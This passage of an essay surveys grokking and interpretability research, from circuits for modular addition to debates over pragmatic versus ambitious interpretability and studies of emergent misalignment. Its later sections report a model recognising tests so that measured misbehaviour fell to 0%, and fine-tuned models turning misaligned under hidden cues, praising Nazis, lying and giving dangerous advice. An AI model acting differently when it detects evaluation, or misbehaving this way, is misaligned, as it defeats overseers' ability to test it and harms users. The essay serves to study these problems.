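On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are 3.2° apart, so the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1. The network gets a wider margin by using several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, each number sits *k* hours further round than the one before. The main network used frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 5. The next number along scores 0.71 on the first circle but −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97 on the others, for a total of about −2.

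Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. The table that turns each number into internal values contained waves of appreciable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of those six. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those units with the formula raised the loss by just 3%.

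Close fits of this kind could still describe a by-product of the real computation. Removing frequencies is a better test, because the explanation implies that the network needs only the five. When the researchers removed any one of the five from the logits, the loss rose significantly. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the five waves from the middle layer's output, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

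### Following the algorithm through training

This explains how the finished network adds, but not yet why it grokked. To connect the two, Nanda and colleagues turned the removal tests into two measures they could track throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those five are removed.

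| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network fits its training data without the five frequencies. In the second, it depends on them more and more, although the training and test losses hardly change. Test performance improves only in the third phase, when the memorised part of the solution disappears, so the sudden improvement is the last stage of a gradual change.

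In this network, experimenters can use the measures to track a counterpart to each of Varma's two circuits. Filan saw a tension over timing, since one might expect test accuracy to rise while the generalising circuit forms. Varma replied that removing the memorising circuit matters as much as building the generalising one, because the two circuits' logits compete.

The measures are seriously limited as explanations of the delay because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which the researchers read from the finished network. The researchers acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the improvement will come. They also attribute the second and third phases to weight decay, partly because the weights shrink during both, but the shrinkage is weaker evidence for this than the removal tests are for the algorithm.

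Similar parts turn up elsewhere. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates pictures of the answers.

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), multiplication looked like an exception because researchers had analysed the networks using the waves suited to addition, which made the networks seem to use every frequency at once. Multiplying numbers written as powers of the same base amounts to adding their exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are described by their exponents, the network again shows a few clear frequencies. Failing to find a model's parts is therefore weak evidence that they are absent, since the researcher may have used the wrong description.

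### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that add in a different way. They call Nanda and colleagues' method Clock and the new one Pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle, but Pizza then takes the midpoint between the two points.

On an ordinary 12-hour clock, every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8. To get the answer, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. In the formulas for the logits, Pizza differs from Clock by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart:

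| Sum | Logit for "4", Clock | Logit for "4", Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 11 + 5 | 1 | 0 |

Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used a 59-hour clock. In one network they fixed the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight each input gets, so that both numbers always got equal weight. Clock has to multiply values together, which attention makes possible, while Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. As expected, in the network with fixed attention the right answer's logit depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, and in an ordinary network it depended on that distance much less. When they gradually adjusted the strength of attention,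 networks switched quite sharply from one method to the other.

The comparison also shows that a formula for the wrong mechanism can fit well. On single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. In a perfect Pizza network, the Clock formula should explain about 81%, because the extra factor averages 0.637 and its square averages 0.5 (0.637² / 0.5 ≈ 0.81). A fit of 80% would therefore be no reason to prefer Clock. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the Clock formula explained 95%, which counts against pure Pizza.

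Many networks used neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers on circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements for future study.

### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and looked at all the first-layer units for one frequency together, instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the same filled disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle, as Pizza does. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the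 Clock representation is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group.

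These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Two networks can share a first layer and still produce logits that depend differently on the distance between the numbers. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes, which the weights don't determine.

The circuit efficiency explanation may not depend on whether a network uses Clock or Pizza. It requires a general solution that needs a smaller parameter norm than memorising, and either method could meet that requirement. In Weisberg's terms, a minimalist model could leave out the choice between them. An experimenter could test this by comparing the norms that Clock and Pizza networks need to produce the same logits.

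### Changing the part and watching the behaviour

Removing a part is a fairly crude test, because most damage makes a network perform worse. Replacing the part's value with a different meaningful value is a stricter test. Suppose a network adds numbers on a 12-hour clock, and the explanation being tested is that certain units store the first number. An experimenter runs the network on 8 + 1, records the values of those units, and then writes them into the same units while the network runs on 3 + 4. If the explanation is right, the network should now output 0, which is 8 + 4 on a 12-hour clock, instead of 7. If the change had only disrupted the network, it would be unlikely to produce exactly that output. Researchers call this an interchange intervention and score an explanation by the share of such swaps that have the predicted result.

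*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using swaps. Putting a part's value from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour. Putting its normal value into a run on the altered prompt tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Using zero, an average or a value from another run as the replacement can lead to different circuits for the same network and task.

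Redundancy is harder to deal with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An experimenter who keeps A and sets B to zero finds that the network still works and concludes that A is the circuit, while another who does the reverse concludes that it is B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle which is right, because both circuits have one unit.

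Intervening on single units in the intact network shows that the circuit includes both A and B. With an input of 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which should be impossible if B is the whole circuit. The same test on B rules out A as the whole circuit.

### When many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how often the usual tests leave just one explanation. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

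They searched in two directions:

- Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had about 536 consistent readings on average, which makes over 45,000 explanations in all.
- Starting from the algorithm, they tested just two candidates with interchange interventions. Both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one reading in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement in the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because it left less of the network idle.

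The first set of counts is less worrying than it looks, because running a circuit on its own tests only whether it is sufficient, and redundancy increases the number of circuits that pass, as in the example of A and B. The second search is harder to dismiss because interchange interventions are the stricter test. Méloux and colleagues suggest making it stricter still by requiring an explanation to account for every internal state and to give causal grounds for any part it leaves out. They doubt that simplicity is an adequate criterion for choosing between explanations, because it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation for having one more unit.

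Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation must be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations. Potochnik's pluralism also allows for several when they answer different questions or simplify in different ways, but Méloux and colleagues held the question and the way of simplifying fixed. Their results are then a problem on Craver's criterion, because an explanation that passes the tests may still be only a how-possibly explanation if an incompatible one also passes them.

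### Larger networks

Whether the problem persists in language models depends on what counts as a different explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five networks of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Given a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, the network should produce D. They used an automatic method that deletes the connections with the least effect, and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the extraction with tokens from the same frequency range.

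The circuits nevertheless functioned similarly. A circuit extracted with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest network, the connections shared across most ranges recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. In a control experiment, the researchers trained small transformers that used two mechanisms, and the same procedure detected the difference. They conclude that a difference in structure alone does not show a difference in mechanism, though they did not look for finer differences inside components.

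Other studies found differences that matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the choices analysts make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit extracted from one version of a task can fail on another, and suggests that a network may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. If so, the tests are weak and the assumption that the task has a single circuit is also wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the groups of units that such an analysis would report, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the network's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

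All of these researchers assume that the explanation should be a circuit. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1990s instead described some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states, so even the kind of part to look for is partly the researcher's choice.

### Virtues as tie-breakers

When several explanations pass, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between them by explanatory virtues, properties that they take to make an explanation more likely to be true. To show why researchers need such a guide, they begin with two teams that analysed the same network on the same algorithmic task. Each team's explanation appeared valid, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent.

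Their list draws on several philosophical traditions and includes accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, the ability to connect separate observations, and reliance on general laws. It also includes being "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would improve its balance of accuracy against complexity. By these standards, explanations in terms of circuits are accurate and testable, but they seldom connect one behaviour with another or follow from any general law about networks.

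The virtues narrow the choice of explanations but don't guarantee that only one will remain. Two very different explanations can both be hard to vary. Different measures of simplicity can also rank the same explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure as an open question.

They are most hopeful about compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. For addition on the 113-hour clock, one proof is to run the network on all 12,769 sums. This proof gives the exact accuracy, but it is as long as the complete calculation and just as unhelpful. A good explanation lets the prover skip most of the cases. If the explanation leaves out something that matters, the prover must assume the worst case, and the guaranteed accuracy falls. The method therefore penalises useless detail as well as missing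 mechanisms. A count of prime-valued weights, for example, would not guarantee any level of accuracy.

Nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger networks. The proofs also concern only a finished network's accuracy, so even a perfect proof would not explain why training took 10,000 passes to produce that network.

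## How the purpose sets the standard

A compact proof may be all someone needs to check a network's accuracy but no help in studying its training. In 2020, the philosopher Wendy Parker developed a general account of how a model's evaluation depends on its purpose. On her adequacy-for-purpose view, evaluating a model means finding out whether it is good enough for a stated purpose, such as predicting or explaining something. Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2024) also lists views that rate a model by how accurately and completely it represents its target, or by how closely it resembles the target in relevant respects.

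### When a model is adequate

Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose that time, even by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if a certain kind of person, using it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose.

The formula for the grokking delay that Truong and colleagues tested has an average error of about 18%, and whether that is accurate enough depends on the use. An experimenter who only wants to know how long to leave a network training can double the predicted delay and will usually have allowed enough time. On the smallest clock, however, the average error is 67%, and if the formula falls short by that much, even the doubled figure covers only two-thirds of the delay. Someone who wants to save a copy of the network just before it groks needs a much smaller error than 18%.

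For Parker, adequacy is a relation between a model and its target, its user, the user's method, the circumstances and the purpose. The complete calculation of a training run represents its target perfectly, but it is inadequate for explaining grokking because no user can pick out the relevant facts. Errors can also matter in one use and not in another. Either of the two sets of constants for the Chinchilla scaling law is good enough to predict the loss of a small network, but at least one will mislead anyone who wants to know how low the loss can go.

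A purpose can include conditions on how the user achieves it. One of Parker's examples is predicting an event for roughly the right reasons, by taking account of the main factors that determine it. Her view accommodates understanding through such conditions. A scaling law can serve a developer who wants a correct forecast, but not yet one who wants the forecast to be based on the actual causes.

The best evidence that a model of training is adequate comes from trying it in its intended use. Developers can't do this before they commit to their largest training run, so they have to rely on smaller runs. The value of that evidence depends on how the large run will differ from the smaller ones.

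### Adequate for whom?

If adequacy depends on the user, the same model of grokking could give one researcher understanding and another none, and nobody could call grokking understood without specifying who understands it. Parker considers a related worry, that her view blames an accurate model for the limitations of the people who use it. She replies that the model is inadequate only for their uses of it and may serve other people well.

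This seems right, and it makes the matter less relative than the objection suggests. Whether a ladder is long enough depends on the wall and the climber, but once these are fixed, it is a plain fact. Similarly, whether weight decay causes the delay in a given network does not depend on who is asking, though people may differ in whether they can use that fact to answer their questions.

The choice of purpose is more troublesome. When nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests considering an easier one. Climate scientists, for example, might use a model to show what could happen instead of what will. This is sensible, but nearly any model is adequate for some purpose if the purpose is modest enough. Even the count of prime-valued weights was adequate for tracking test accuracy in the runs that suggested it. Researchers should therefore state the purpose before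 they see the results, as Serlin and Lapsley's rule requires for acceptable errors.

That safeguard assumes that the people who make a model know what others will use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data models when different people generate and use them. Her example comes from microbiome research, but the same problem arises with scaling laws. A team that fits one to divide its own budget can't know whether someone else will use it to estimate losses at 300 times that budget.

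### Seven aims for a theory of training

Simon and colleagues' proposed science of training, which they call learning mechanics, is meant to resemble physics. Simon and colleagues set it seven aims:

| Aim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fundamental | Derivations that start from the equations of training, with any interim assumptions eventually explained |
| Mathematical | Unambiguous statements about quantities |
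| Predictive | Claims that simple, repeatable measurements support |
| Comprehensive | One account of the training process, the internal representations and the final weights |
| Intuitive | Simple insight in preference to technical complexity |
| Useful | Less trial and error over settings, tools for designing datasets, foundations for safety work |
| Humble | Explicit limits on where the theory applies |

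No model of training discussed so far achieves all seven aims. Scaling laws are mathematical, predictive and useful but not fundamental. Circuit efficiency is intuitive and led to novel predictions, but its power law seems to be wrong. The central flow does well on mathematics and prediction but relies on measurements for the upward pull on sharpness. The list has no order of priority, so a researcher can't use it to decide which aim to sacrifice when two conflict.

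In keeping with their aim of humility, Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this to keep their account of realistic training simple. Grokking in a tiny transformer trained on clock addition is one such case. Learning mechanics could therefore meet its own standard and still leave grokking unexplained.

A theory of training could serve scientific, practical and safety-related purposes. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a science of heat, and the engines helped motivate thermodynamics, which went on to explain much else. A theory of training might likewise explain more than neural networks. It could also replace guesswork in designing networks, and it could help governments, which will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. In Parker's terms, a theory could be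 adequate for one of these purposes and not for another.

### What the theory has been useful for

Both supporters and critics cite one practical success, maximal update parameterisation, a method for choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Developers would like to tune these on a small network and reuse them on a large one, but the best learning rate usually changes with the network's width. The method rescales the settings so that wide and narrow networks learn in comparable ways.

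Suppose a unit multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An optimiser such as Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If every input is about 1 and all the changes push the sum in the same direction, one step at a learning rate of 0.001 changes the sum by roughly 0.001 × *n*, which is 0.26 for 256 inputs and 4.1 for 4,096. Dividing the learning rate by 16 for the wider network brings the change back to 0.26.

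In an interview with Imbue, the company that funds his research, Jamie Simon said that developers used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He compared it to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know how stresses change with size.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical assessment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, acknowledges this success but finds few others. The reviewer objects that research in learning mechanics has mainly led to more research that explains known phenomena after the fact. The reviewer also argues that even the hyperparameter rules can be found by experiment or derived from simple toy models, and reports hearing from engineers who work on large language models that academic theories of this kind had not helped them.

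A commenter replied that the theory is impressive and that its failure to help with the largest systems is informative. If good theories of the learning process explain so little about these systems, the missing complexity is probably in the data. Neuroscientists likewise need to understand single neurons to know how much of the brain's complexity must come from how neurons are organised.

The reviewer was not persuaded. By 2016, researchers had shown that networks easily learn random labels, which contain no pattern that applies to new examples, so theorists already knew that an explanation of generalisation must refer to what the network is asked to learn. Data cannot be the whole explanation, because learning also depends on the system being trained. The reviewer also saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful than the theory of learning had been.

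The complaint about retrodiction is somewhat too strong. The central flow correctly predicted the sizes of oscillations that nobody had used to build it, and Cagnetta and colleagues derived the exponents for two kinds of text before comparing them with trained networks. The complaint about usefulness is more convincing, because neither result yet helps anyone train a large network. But usefulness is a poor guide to understanding. Schaipp and colleagues used their convex theorem to choose better learning rates, although they couldn't explain why it worked.

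### Whether isolated puzzles are worth solving

Jeffares and van der Schaar apply the test of usefulness to grokking and double descent. They contrast narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which fit one phenomenon but imply nothing reliable about others, with broad explanatory theories of, for example, optimisation or generalisation. If grokking harmed real systems, a narrow explanation might help engineers prevent it. But grokking rarely occurs outside small algorithmic tasks, so explaining it in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. Double descent likewise tends to disappear with suitable regularisation, which may be why it generally doesn't appear in studies of scaling.

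Jeffares and van der Schaar think researchers should still study phenomena such as double descent, and recommend using them to test broad theories. Double descent was valuable because it seemed to contradict the general principle that once a network is complex enough to start overfitting, making it more complex only makes its predictions worse. Practitioners had relied on that principle when deciding whether to build a larger network. Small experiments also let people with little computing power contribute. Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to do more to compare rival explanations and register predictions in advance.

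They answer three objections:

- Some research is driven purely by curiosity. They reply that few researchers in deep learning are indifferent to practical value, and cite a survey in which over half of machine-learning papers explicitly claimed relevance to the real world.
- Researchers already know that the value of such work lies in its broader implications. They reply that typical papers don't show it, because many explain one phenomenon without connecting it to anything else.
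- Nobody can tell in advance which explanations will be useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies depend on such estimates.

Jeffares and van der Schaar's answer about curiosity is the weakest, since it describes what most researchers want without showing that the others are mistaken. Parker's view allows accurate representation to be a purpose in its own right. Jeffares and van der Schaar also say that two explanations can be equally accurate and differ only in utility, so their argument is about where researchers should direct their effort, not whether anyone understands grokking.

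The third objection also has some force. Prieto and colleagues' study of numerical precision began with networks that failed to grok and ended with a more stable way of turning logits into probabilities. Jeffares and van der Schaar count this as a broader benefit of grokking research, but few people would have predicted this result from the original question.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

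Interpretability researchers had a similar argument in late 2025 about work whose purpose is to make future AI systems safe. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's systems that stand in for a problem expected in more capable ones.

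Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the network had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the network ran, a technique called steering. The network then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers understood the network very incompletely, but well enough to show that the 0% was misleading. They couldn't establish 8% as the true rate, because steering only partly removed the awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind also warn that such interventions can have side effects that look like the behaviour under study.

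The team had become wary of measures that lack a purpose through its own work with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal values down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For months the team tried to reduce the error in reconstructing the original values from these features. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had expected detectors built from the features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

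In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, defended the goal of fully understanding networks for two main reasons. First, a network that is scheming may behave the same as one that is not, but a mechanistic account could distinguish them. Second, people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

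Gao also argued that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a network's internal values with what their explanation implies and measure how much performance suffers. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest such measures, so there is plenty of room for progress. As evidence of progress, he compared a 2022 circuit made of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, with newer circuits that explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about six channels and units. However, the newer circuits come from networks that his team trained from scratch to be easy to interpret.

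One commenter replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable because a person cannot hold all the detail of a large network in mind. Even one certain answer would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates it. If the ambitious side settles for more robust answers instead of certain ones, the commenter saw little reason to keep calling it ambitious. A supporter answered that pragmatic methods may ultimately achieve less, because training a network against a warning signal also rewards hiding the signal.

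In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that choosing projects for their expected impact steers people away from deep science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

Both sides want measurable progress, and Google DeepMind accepts making successful predictions about a network as a proxy task. The two sides disagree about whether complete explanations should be judged by their faithfulness to the network or by what people can do with them. The answer depends partly on how much future systems will differ from present ones, which experiments on present systems cannot settle. Others still pursue the ambitious goal. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center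 calls its search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet".

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to interpret neural networks. In one design, an encoder reduces a network's internal activity to a short list of concepts, and a decoder that sees only the list must answer questions about the network's behaviour. Such an assistant might eventually understand the network completely. In Parker's terms, the assistant would then be the user, and a person would understand only as much as the list conveys.

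### A safety case: emergent misalignment

Google DeepMind suggest, as a proxy task, stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding, which Betley and others reported in 2025. They had fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, which means they took an already capable model and trained it further on a smaller dataset. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

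In the best-known explanation, a network trained on vast amounts of text learns to imitate many personas, and fine-tuning on bad behaviour may strengthen the features that represent a bad one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare networks before and after fine-tuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned network they examined, and they could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by steering with it.

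Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four other networks. Strengthening single features produced misbehaviour in up to 62% of answers from well-behaved networks, and steering returned misaligned networks almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Restoring good behaviour is better evidence that the misbehaviour depends on these features than inducing misbehaviour is, because many kinds of interference might make a network misbehave.

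Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original network's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the network behaved worse on prompts closer to that centre. The rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of network and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. They found no general direction of misalignment that transferred between networks, and concluded that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

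Another account holds that fine-tuning damages the network's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a way to separate this from the simpler persona account. Researchers would fine-tune the network on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires differently for each character. If its usual assistant character still becomes harmful, the effect can occur without a loss of distinctions between characters.

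Such tests are needed because the evidence for each account comes from different code, data, networks and training methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that because of these differences, nobody can yet test the accounts against each other, and the cause is unresolved. The phenomenon itself may not be uniform, since networks trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations.

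### Reducing the effect

Current knowledge is often adequate for reducing emergent misalignment on standard tests. Besides using steering, Wang and colleagues reversed the effect by fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even when the data was unrelated to alignment. Researchers supervised by Google DeepMind prevented the effect without changing the data by removing unwanted concepts from the network's internal activity during fine-tuning.

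Another remedy requires no theory of personas. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that networks master the narrow task before they start to misbehave in general. Stopping training early avoided the misbehaviour in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Where developers had no access to intermediate versions of a network, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour and kept 97.7% of task performance. A successful remedy can be compatible with several accounts of the cause, so it does little to show which account is right.

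How easily misalignment can be reversed also needs checking. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few examples of good behavior seemed to realign a network almost immediately, but this was largely because they differed in length from the bad examples. When the lengths matched, networks could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Predicting when it will occur

Predictions are less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the effect consistently in only 2 of the 12 open networks it tested. Larger networks were affected more severely, but the correlation between size and severity was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation in severity (0.67² ≈ 0.45). A developer who knows only a network's size can therefore make a rough guess at best about how severely it will be affected.

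It is easier to predict which prompts will bring out the misbehaviour. Li and colleagues' distances do this fairly well, and their method still worked when they paraphrased the prompts or added random tokens. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a network's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer who wants to catch the problem during development needs a warning they can rely on, but the toxic persona feature only sometimes gave one before the network's answers showed anything wrong.

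The amount of bad training data poorly predicts how a network will answer a particular question. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations, the average rate of misbehaviour on prompts resembling the code rose with the share of code. On some individual questions, however, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and this pattern persisted when they trained six networks at each of the key shares. None of the explanations accounts for such a peak.

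### Assuring that it is absent

Current knowledge is inadequate for assurance. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed a remark in the prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the bad training data.

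They got larger effects with insecure code mixed into harmless conversations. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as a string in the programming language Python:

| Network | Share of insecure code | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
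| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who saw only the third column might well release any of these networks. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not remove the problem either. Inoculation prompting also failed to remove it. This method adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as that the user wants insecure code for teaching. Statements of a similar form then triggered the misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when the network trained on answers it had produced or on answers that included reasoning.

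More testing of the same kind cannot close this gap. If 100 answers to a question are all harmless, the true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers, all harmless, and even that would not show how the model responds to an untested cue. This is the strongest point in favour of Gao's side, because testers need some account of what can act as a cue to know where to stop looking.

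Li and colleagues' account is a candidate because it implies that the dangerous prompts are those closest to the fine-tuning data, which fits the fish and the Python strings. A tester could use it to decide which prompts to try first. But with a correlation of −0.73, the model still behaves worse on many prompts than their distance from the data suggests, and an assurance has to cover those prompts too.

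## How researchers decide to stop

Researchers cannot test every cue that might trigger emergent misalignment or run every experiment that bears on grokking, so they stop at some point, usually without saying why. Varma, Shah and colleagues are an exception, because two of them later discussed why they stopped.

A reader asked Shah whether the team would study how the critical dataset size changes in larger networks. He replied that they were moving on to other work because the research on grokking had taken longer than they expected and was less useful for alignment than they had hoped. Its limited usefulness had not surprised them much, since they had expected from the start that this kind of science would either produce an occasional big success or need a lot of progress before it had practical use.

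Shah also estimated how long continuing would take. With its existing code, the team could probably run the first experiments in a week, possibly a day. A strong engineer starting from scratch might need two weeks. These experiments would establish something like "under these settings, the critical size rises with the number of layers". The hard part would be turning that into a general claim. For example, deeper networks might need a lower learning rate, and the trend might reverse once the experimenter lowers it. Shah invented this example, but Porian and colleagues ran into much the same problem with scaling laws. Shah thought a general answer could take months or years.

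The team knew that the explanation was incomplete, and none of these reasons implies otherwise. On AXRP, Filan proposed testing it further by finding a case of grokking that does not depend on weight decay, retraining the network on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, and seeing whether it ungroks. Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, though he said the amount of data might be the wrong thing to vary, and he reported no such experiment. He was also fairly sure he remembered that ungrokking takes longer when weight decay is weaker, a result the team left out of its paper. The team did add a section on how ungrokking differs from ordinary forgetting, because reviewers kept asking about it.

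Varma chose projects as much to suit his skills as for the questions they addressed. He had come from software engineering with no research experience, and looked for projects that good, fast engineering would speed up. By the time of the interview, he preferred high-risk, high-reward work that might need years of preparation. He had moved to sparse autoencoders, partly because they seemed to be a more direct way to interpret the largest networks, with engineering as the main obstacle, though Filan thought that plenty of science remained. A researcher who chooses projects this way has little reason to keep studying grokking once the remaining work is mostly slow interpretation.

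### When another experiment is worth its cost

Shah's reasons amount to a comparison of benefits and drawbacks, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a team is 80% confident in an explanation and is deciding whether to base its next project on it. The project will gain the team 10 weeks of work if the explanation is right and lose it 20 weeks if the explanation is wrong. Going ahead gains the team an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 weeks, so without further evidence it should go ahead.

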